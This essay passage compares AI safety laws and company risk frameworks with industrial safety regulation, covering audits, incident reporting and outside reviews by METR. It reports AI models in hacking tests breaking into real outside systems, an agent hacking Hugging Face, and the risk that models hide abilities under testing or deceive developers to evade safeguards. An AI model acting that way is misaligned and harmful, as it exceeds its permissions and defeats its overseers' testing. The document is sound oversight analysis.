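California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

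The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

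The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The law only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company could apparently comply by writing that it seldom uses outside evaluators.

Like the RMP rule, SB 53 sets several clocks:

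- Every year, a large developer reviews its framework.
- Within 30 days of a material change to the framework, it publishes the new version and its reasons.
- By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part.
- Every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may set a different "reasonable" schedule for itself.

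New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law mainly in creating a dedicated regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that is funded by the large developers and can write further rules. A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule.

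New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement" and renew it every two years, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Unlike the filing the RMP rule requires every five years, it contains no safety information.

Neither law requires an audit or gives officials the right to inspect a company. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law leaves this out. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the audits would have started in 2030 to give AI auditing firms time to grow.

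California relies partly on employees instead. A developer may not punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Employees could reveal problems that an inspector would miss, but only if they notice them and are willing to speak up.

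### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, and following its chapter on safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

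Each signatory writes a framework, gives an unredacted copy to the Commission's AI Office, and assesses at least every 12 months whether the framework is adequate and being followed. It also sends the office a report on each covered model and normally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Signatories must usually bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

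Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The companies' own documents

AI companies wrote risk frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google its Frontier Safety Framework. Each lists dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and describes what the company will do as its models get close to having them. OpenAI, for example, rates models "High" or "Critical" in a few areas and requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model.

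All three companies publish safety reports alongside major models. Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on its models as a group, including unreleased ones. The first came out in February 2026 and the second in August. These periodic reports are the closest any AI developer comes to refiling a risk management plan, as chemical plants do.

Anthropic also has a separate "frontier compliance framework," which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticized as weaker, with no binding provisions on internal use of the company's models. He also objected that the latest version of Anthropic's main policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

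SB 53 gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. It punishes large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, so specific promises add more legal risk than vague ones. Coglianese and Lazer predicted the same behaviour from firms that must write their own rules. Companies may also need flexibility, since they can't know what next year's models will do.

### How the AI duties compare with the RMP rule

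| | RMP rule | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code | Companies' own frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Sites with enough of a listed chemical (11,510 in 2023) | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Signatories with models posing systemic risk | The company that wrote the framework |
| **What they write** | Worst case, accident history, prevention program | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California, plus ownership details | Framework, and a report on each model | Framework, and reports on models |
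| **How often they review it** | Every 5 years | Every year | Every year | Every year; reports on top models every 6 months | When the company chooses, if no law applies |
| **Who sees it** | EPA, and the public in part | The public, with redactions; internal-use summaries go only to the state | Same as California | The AI Office, unredacted | The public, with redactions |
| **Who may inspect** | EPA | No inspection power | No inspection power | The Commission | Whoever the company invites |
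| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 6 months | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
| **Maximum fine** | More than $100,000 a day for each violation | $1 million for each violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | None |

AI companies have to review their documents more often than chemical plants do, but the American AI laws have weaker enforcement. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with just enough revenue to count as a large developer takes in about every 18 hours. A chemical plant's fines accumulate daily and can reach $1 million within ten days.

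The risk of losing customers or being sued by investors may deter companies more than the fine does. Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company could face these consequences only if someone discovers that its statement is false.

The AI incident rules also cover much less than the RMP rule. A chemical plant must list a release that sends even one worker for medical treatment, and must investigate serious near misses. An AI developer in California or New York must report only a "critical safety incident", which means theft or loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

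Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking part in hacking tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Neither state law requires a report of such a break-in unless it hurts somebody, does catastrophic damage or involves that kind of deception. Anthropic's disclosure therefore appears to have been voluntary.

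This limits what can be learned from the laws about whether the reviews prevent harm. California's first yearly summary of reported incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Both will be anonymised totals. If the definitions work as written, those totals may be zero or close to it whatever the companies do.

### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In early December 2026 it had three proposals before it, which the newsletter Transformer compared in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Stricter state laws would remain in force.

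| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator, evaluations and blocking power, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

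The MONITOR Act would come closest to the British offshore regime. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to having resident inspectors, as meat plants do. Mowshowitz also describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. He considered it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others.

### Grading twelve frameworks

The most detailed check of what companies have promised comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, giving a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each company on each criterion.

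Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its competitors on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each point |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
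| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that companies could score much higher by adopting promises their competitors already make. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. These practices are standard in other industries and need no new science. Even if companies adopted their competitors' promises, scores would be lowest for analysing risks, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

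Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the source of the criteria, gives the example of a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. American aviation rules are much stricter and allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Most AI frameworks instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable", so an outsider can't tell when a company has exceeded its own limit.

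Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often promise only to "consider" steps such as pausing development. Several companies judge their own risk relative to their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

The scores measure the documents, so a company could raise its score by writing a longer framework without changing anything else. The researchers acknowledge that companies may not do what their documents promise, that the scoring focused more on whether a commitment existed than on how good it was, and that it involved judgement. SaferAI wrote the standard it applied, and several people worked on both papers. The percentages are most useful for comparing companies, because different criteria could have raised or lowered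 every score. Even the comparisons are out of date, because Anthropic has since rewritten the top-scoring policy.

### An outside reviewer reads Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments. Its reviews provide the best evidence on whether a company's reasoning about a particular model is sound, which scores can't show.

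METR (2025) agreed in its first review that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was low. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In its next, harsher review, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development.

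The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and covers February to July. One section is about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Like a safety case, this section argues from a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic already knows about would probably be small. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

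This time Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A commentary for cybersecurity readers, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also notes that Anthropic disclosed in the report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The gap affected the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Like the waterworks valve that nobody had tested, the filters were a safeguard that the company had chosen but not kept working.

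Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his opinion of Anthropic had improved moderately, because he had expected at least as many mistakes and had not expected the company to disclose them all. He added that this assumes the company had not left out the worst ones.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring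 was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing will stop holding as Anthropic's models become more capable. A small chlorine tank is safe for a town because it can't hold enough gas to harm many people, even if its valves fail. If the company installs a bigger tank each year, the town's safety comes to depend on the valves. Similarly, the risk from Anthropic's models can stay "low" only if the safeguards or the training improve enough to make up for the added capability, and METR found those parts of the argument least convincing.

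The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part, though it cut nothing and METR says its conclusions did not change.

### More access, more redactions

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in which it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. According to the headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

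The first results appeared on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had revised that threshold since its previous report. According to the commentary on the August report, its best tests of these abilities had also "saturated", meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure how capable they were. Even an honest company has a lot of room to decide that its models haven't crossed a threshold when it sets the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results.

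A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR described the redactions it considered important, but readers must take much of the reasoning on trust.

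Anthropic removed nothing from the light review, over which it held a veto, but it removed most of the key evidence from the deeper one. The deeper an outsider looks, the more trade secrets the findings will contain. Chemical regulators face the same problem, but an EPA inspector can read a hazard analysis that the public never sees and then order changes, whereas METR can't order anything.

The reviews may also have made Anthropic look harder at its own records. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three of the four break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to show METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed, which included the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them in a second-stage scan, and found no other case as serious. We can't tell from one example how often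 preparing for an outside review exposes incidents that a company has missed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would start operating without permission. In a later progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic reviews of a whole company are a much more promising way to assess misalignment than the usual check of one model at its public release. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a check at release would miss that period.

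All this evidence concerns one unusually open company, which invited its reviewer. METR's agreement that the risk was low is stronger evidence than the company's own assessment, but it doesn't show that the risk is low at developers that have published less or allowed no outside review.

### Did a developer break its own framework?

The clearest public dispute involves OpenAI. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating, and that the company had released this one without them.

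According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The state attorney general, the only official who can sue under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

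The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. A court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and OpenAI both wrote it and is the best witness to what it intended. The court would then have to decide whether the model could work independently for long periods, a question on which OpenAI relied on its own assessment. Stelling and colleagues had noted earlier that what counts as violating a framework "remains legally unclear".

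X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent under testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to OpenAI's surprise. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also delayed a release for a safety review. Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, reports that OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, but still planned a wide release. The April 2025 version of the framework requires safeguards for "Critical" models during development as well as at release, so the plan did not in itself break the framework. It was up to OpenAI to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

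Google faced a similar complaint before California's law took effect. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused it of breaking a voluntary safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published full details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the power to rule on the dispute.

### Hiring software in New York City

The laws on frontier AI are too new to have much of a compliance record. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to choose staff, has been enforceable since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results.

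If software recommends 40 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one to get an "impact ratio" of 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law requires only the audit, the summary and a notice to applicants. It sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to change anything.

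For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or just under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The employers without audit reports did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law, which is why the researchers chose the title.

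Employers also have an incentive not to publish. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to any rejected applicant who wants to sue, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so the fines can add up, but only if the city notices.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about the law to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also checked the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

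Those 17 might not all hold up under a legal challenge, because the law defines the tools it covers so loosely. But both teams were checking whether a company had posted an audit summary and told applicants about the software, which is far simpler than checking a catastrophic risk assessment.

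## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

Industrial safety offers AI regulators at least six possible lessons. The evidence for them ranges from a randomised trial to a thought experiment, and none of it comes from preventing disasters as large as those the AI laws target.

### Require action as well as a plan

In California, injuries fell after inspectors cited employers for specific failures, such as not training workers, but not after citations for a missing document. This is fair evidence that a duty to write a plan does little by itself, though it concerns everyday injuries and comes from only one of two datasets. However, pollution fell under a group of state laws, some of which did not require factories to follow their own plans.

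Europe's AI rules already require companies to act on their risk assessments. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that covers severe risks, a company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold back the model, then repeat the assessment. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must include a safety margin.

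The best objection to requiring specific actions for AI is that nobody yet knows which ones work. EPA can make a waterworks test its shut-off valve because a working valve stops a chlorine leak. But Stelling and colleagues found that, for safeguards against losing control of a model, most companies described research still to be done. If a safeguard doesn't exist, a law can only require companies not to build or release the model. That would cost them much more than testing a valve, and they will resist it harder.

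### Give outsiders the power and skill to check

The inspection lotteries suggest that a government inspection cuts everyday injuries by around a tenth. This is among the best-supported findings about industrial safety, though nobody has shown the same effect for explosions. Inspectors also need expertise. Every American meat plant had inspectors, but they generally couldn't judge whether a safety plan was any good.

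Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that outsiders will find it harder each year to learn how to evaluate the most advanced AI models, because people learn this by building them and the knowledge stays inside the companies. A regulator could then come to depend on the firms it checks. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

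Governments can hire experts, however, and they have few companies to oversee. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, or about 7 to 20 per company. They warned that the law's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, which would spread the staff more thinly.

One proposed model for recruitment is Britain's AI Security Institute, which has attracted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with pay that is unusually high for government. The institute has skilled staff but no regulations to enforce.

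### Change who chooses and pays the auditor

A trial in Gujarat cut false reports of compliance by 80% by stopping plants from choosing and paying their auditors and by adding random rechecks. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for any of these lessons, though it supports the combination of changes more than any one of them.

AI developers still mostly choose their own evaluators, though the EU chapter requires them to explain their choice. When outsiders test a released model, the chapter normally lets the company delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have independent funding and a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. They base this on the NTSB, which is independent of the airlines and the FAA and publishes its findings in full.

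The main difficulty is that the Gujarat engineers could measure the same chimney again, while no instrument measures the chance that a model will deceive its developer. Parts of an AI audit can still be repeated. The chapter already requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office could also rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same model. Rerunning tests would expose false scores but not tests that measure the wrong thing, which was closer to METR's worry about Anthropic's methods. Assigning auditors at random also requires a pool of competent ones, and few people can evaluate these models.

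### Fix the incident criteria before judging the rule

One lesson that is hard to dispute is that nobody can tell whether a rule prevents accidents without a record of incidents, though keeping the record may not prevent any itself. Neither the American pipeline rule nor Britain's offshore safety case regime has proper figures from before it took effect.

The EU chapter is a better start than the American state laws, because it covers more kinds of incident:

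| What the model led to | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must also report the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during hacking tests, which California's definition leaves out, might count here as serious cybersecurity breaches.

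Counting lesser incidents makes it much easier to test whether a rule works. Suppose ten developers together have 30 such incidents a year, and a new rule halves the rate. The one-sided 5% test described earlier would detect the change within a year about 92% of the time. With two incidents a year, detecting the same halving would take a decade or more.

Because AI changes quickly, a definition of an incident written in 2026 may miss the harms of 2028, and the number of incidents may rise simply because models do more work. Regulators can deal with much of this by continuing the old count whenever they start a new one, and by recording how much work the models do, just as a pipeline regulator needs to know how many miles of pipe there are. Even then, a low count of small incidents would not show that the risk of a large one is low, since Elliott and colleagues found no significant link between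 the two in chemical plants.

### Protect firms that report costly hazards

The evidence that legal protection would lead firms to report more hazards is weak because it is mostly theoretical. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm may benefit from hiding a hazard that is expensive to fix, and benefit more from not looking for hazards. The model doesn't show how much more firms would report with legal protection. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites the FAA's anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots as a precedent for AI, but gives no figures on the system's results.

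Companies that sign the EU chapter "recognise that the reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". This offers some reassurance but does not protect them from penalties. The chapter's lead drafters also thought that European law did not fully protect whistleblowers and asked the AI Office to set up an anonymous channel for them.

Protecting companies that report dangers can allow them to leave those dangers unfixed. A regulator could avoid this by waiving the penalty for the hazard itself but keeping the penalty for failing to fix it. Even then, anonymity that works among thousands of pilots may fail among ten AI developers, because a description of the incident could be enough to identify the company. The greatest harm to a company from reporting may also be a delayed release while competitors carry on, which no legal protection can remove.

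### Tie reviews to changes in the system

Under what engineers call "management of change", chemical plants in Program 3 of the RMP rule must review any change to their chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before they make it. The company records the technical reason for the change and its effect on safety, and trains the affected staff before restarting the process. Like-for-like replacements are exempt, so a waterworks can swap a worn connector for an identical one without a review, but it must do a review before replacing its cylinders with a ten-ton tank.

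Suppose an AI developer reviews its framework every January, and in February lets its model run programs on users' computers. The developer wouldn't review that change for 11 months, and by then a newer model might have replaced the old one. Under management of change, the developer would assess the risk before turning the feature on.

| | Yearly review | Management of change |
|---|---|---|
| **What starts it** | The calendar | A proposed change |
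| **When it happens** | Up to a year after a change | Before the change |
| **What it can miss** | A risky change between two reviews | Many small changes that add up |
| **How a firm can weaken it** | Repeat last year's answers | Call the change minor |

Under the EU chapter, a company must assess its framework every year, or sooner if something such as a near miss suggests that the framework is inadequate. If the company plans a change that would undermine its case for a model's safety, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. For changes that stay inside the company, the new assessment is due only within "a reasonable amount of time".

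Much depends on who decides which changes matter. The chapter excuses a company from updating its report every six months if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (what it has the means to do, such as the tools it can use) have not changed. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the exception applies if capabilities have not "materially" changed, with no mention of tendencies or affordances. The chapter also requires lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, while OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them. OpenAI may follow the stricter text in practice, and the AI Office can hold it to the code.

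Management of change can also fail when a firm approves a long series of small steps. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing gradually gave the 737 MAX's flight-control software more authority and made it rely on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable, yet the software later forced down the noses of two aircraft, and the pilots couldn't stop it. Suppose five updates to an AI model each make it 8% better at a dangerous task, and only an improvement of at least 10% triggers a review. The model ends up 47% better (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47) without any review. Reviewing the model on a fixed schedule would catch this, and so would comparing each update with the last full assessment instead of the previous update.

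There is very little evidence on how often to review a plan. Industrial rules set intervals of one to five years, but none of the studies described so far compares one interval with another, so reviewing an AI framework every year or every six months is a guess. None of the studies isolates the effect of management of change either, though the reasoning behind it is sound. On the Nimrod, for example, later modifications made the hot duct more dangerous.

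EPA could test intervals by randomly giving some chemical plants shorter ones, though it would probably have to measure the quality of their safety programs rather than accidents, which are rare. The AI Office couldn't run the same experiment with only 15 companies.

### How AI hazards differ from chemical ones

Several differences between AI developers and chemical plants make plans less useful. Some of the same differences make inspection easier.

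| Difference | Effect on plans | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of developers, against 11,510 registered chemical facilities | Too few firms to show statistically whether plans work | Easier, since inspectors could be at every firm all year |
| Companies replace models within months | A plan can be out of date before its next review | Harder for occasional visits, less so for resident inspectors |
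| Nobody fully understands how models fail | The company's team can't list every hazard | Harder, since inspectors may not know what to look for either |
| Harm may happen far from the developer | No equivalent of the circle drawn around a chemical plant | Harder, since a visit to the developer doesn't show the harm |
| Inspectors can test an exact copy of the system | A developer can try out a safeguard before relying on it | Easier, unless the model behaves differently under test |

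The last row needs a caution because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an advanced model might hide dangerous abilities during testing. Chemical inspectors have never had to deal with this problem, since a valve doesn't work better when an inspector is watching. An AI inspector would need to see how the model behaves in ordinary use as well as during tests.

The distance between the developer and the harm weakens incident reporting too. A chemical company soon learns that its gas has reached the neighbours, but an AI developer may never hear that a customer used its model to attack a hospital's computers. The EU chapter therefore tells companies to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media as well as their own data.

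The most serious difference is that there may not be enough small AI accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries developed their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible or global. Small AI incidents have already happened, such as the break-ins during tests, and each can expose a weak safeguard. It is less clear that we can learn anything from them about risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

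A long period without a disaster can also mislead the people in charge. Barkett and colleagues take the term "normalization of deviance" from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are drifting in the same way, with each trouble-free release making it harder to argue for caution. They acknowledge that their comparison can't show how often such drift ends in disaster, because all three cases they chose did.

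### How researchers would adapt industrial methods

Coglianese and Crum think detailed AI rules would be unrealistic and even unwise, because AI tools differ greatly and keep changing. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating if it picks up the same pattern from zip codes. They would instead require firms to manage their own risks, an approach they compare to a leash rather than a guardrail. They accept a few narrow rules, such as requiring chatbots to offer a crisis hotline when a user asks about self-harm.

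Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's pollution study and a fall in foodborne illness after food companies had to write safety plans as evidence that this approach works, but neither concerns rare disasters. The National Academies committee thought that management-based rules suit rare catastrophes only if firms can do the analysis. If developers don't understand how their models fail, their plans will miss some of the same hazards as a detailed rule would. Coglianese and Crum also warn that firms may only "go through the motions" unless someone audits them.

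Other researchers want to apply more of the industrial method to AI. Campos and colleagues would start with a limit on tolerable risk, ideally set by a regulator, and derive pairs of thresholds from it. In each pair, one threshold specifies a level of model capability and the other specifies how well safeguards must work once a model reaches that level.

For example, suppose the limit is a 1% chance a year of one kind of disaster, and experts estimate that a model with a certain test score would create a 4% chance without safeguards. The safeguards must then stop at least 75% of the danger (1 − 1/4). If the next model would create a 20% chance, they must stop at least 95%. A company whose safeguards can stop only 75% can't go ahead with the second model. Developers could do most of this work before training a model, so it need not delay the release. The 4% and 20% estimates are the weak point,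 because there is no accident record to check them against.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes writers on domestic AI safety regulation as quite optimistic that it can build on "proven frameworks" from older industries. But even Britain's offshore regime and Europe's Seveso directives have not been proven to prevent rare disasters.

Another group concentrates on the first step of any plan, noticing the hazard. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that AI companies mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method that engineers already use in aviation and other industries. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps which people and machines control what, asks how each control action could be unsafe, and then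 works out why that might happen. For the waterworks' automatic valve, the third step gives four possibilities:

- The valve doesn't close when chlorine leaks.
- It closes when nothing is leaking, so the town's water goes untreated.
- It closes too late.
- It reopens too soon.

In the second case, every part may be working as designed, as when fumes from a cleaning product set off the detector. An analysis that looked only for broken parts would miss this problem. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of an AI safety case and found causes of failure that the sketch had not covered, though it was not meant to be complete. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The defects they found suggested that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Neither result shows that STPA prevents more harm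 than another careful method would, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

The usual complaint about STPA is that it takes too long. Mylius replies that companies can reuse much of the analysis and have AI models do part of it. That would save time, but staff might then learn less about their own system, as happened when outside consultants wrote safety cases for railway companies.

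*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. Most safety cases proposed for AI try to show that a finished model is safe to release, largely because testers could not get it to do serious harm. In older industries, the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only one part of the evidence. A full case for AI would also cover the choice of training data, the training itself and monitoring after release. Without this, they warn, safety cases may become "paper safety", meaning documents that do not make the system safer.

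Their criticism fits METR's point that a check at release misses the months when a company may already be using the model internally. The Nimrod safety case also came late, about 30 years after the aircraft entered service. But starting early and updating regularly does not guarantee a sound analysis. Tesoro's refinery renewed its hazard analysis for years without anyone evaluating the safeguards in it.
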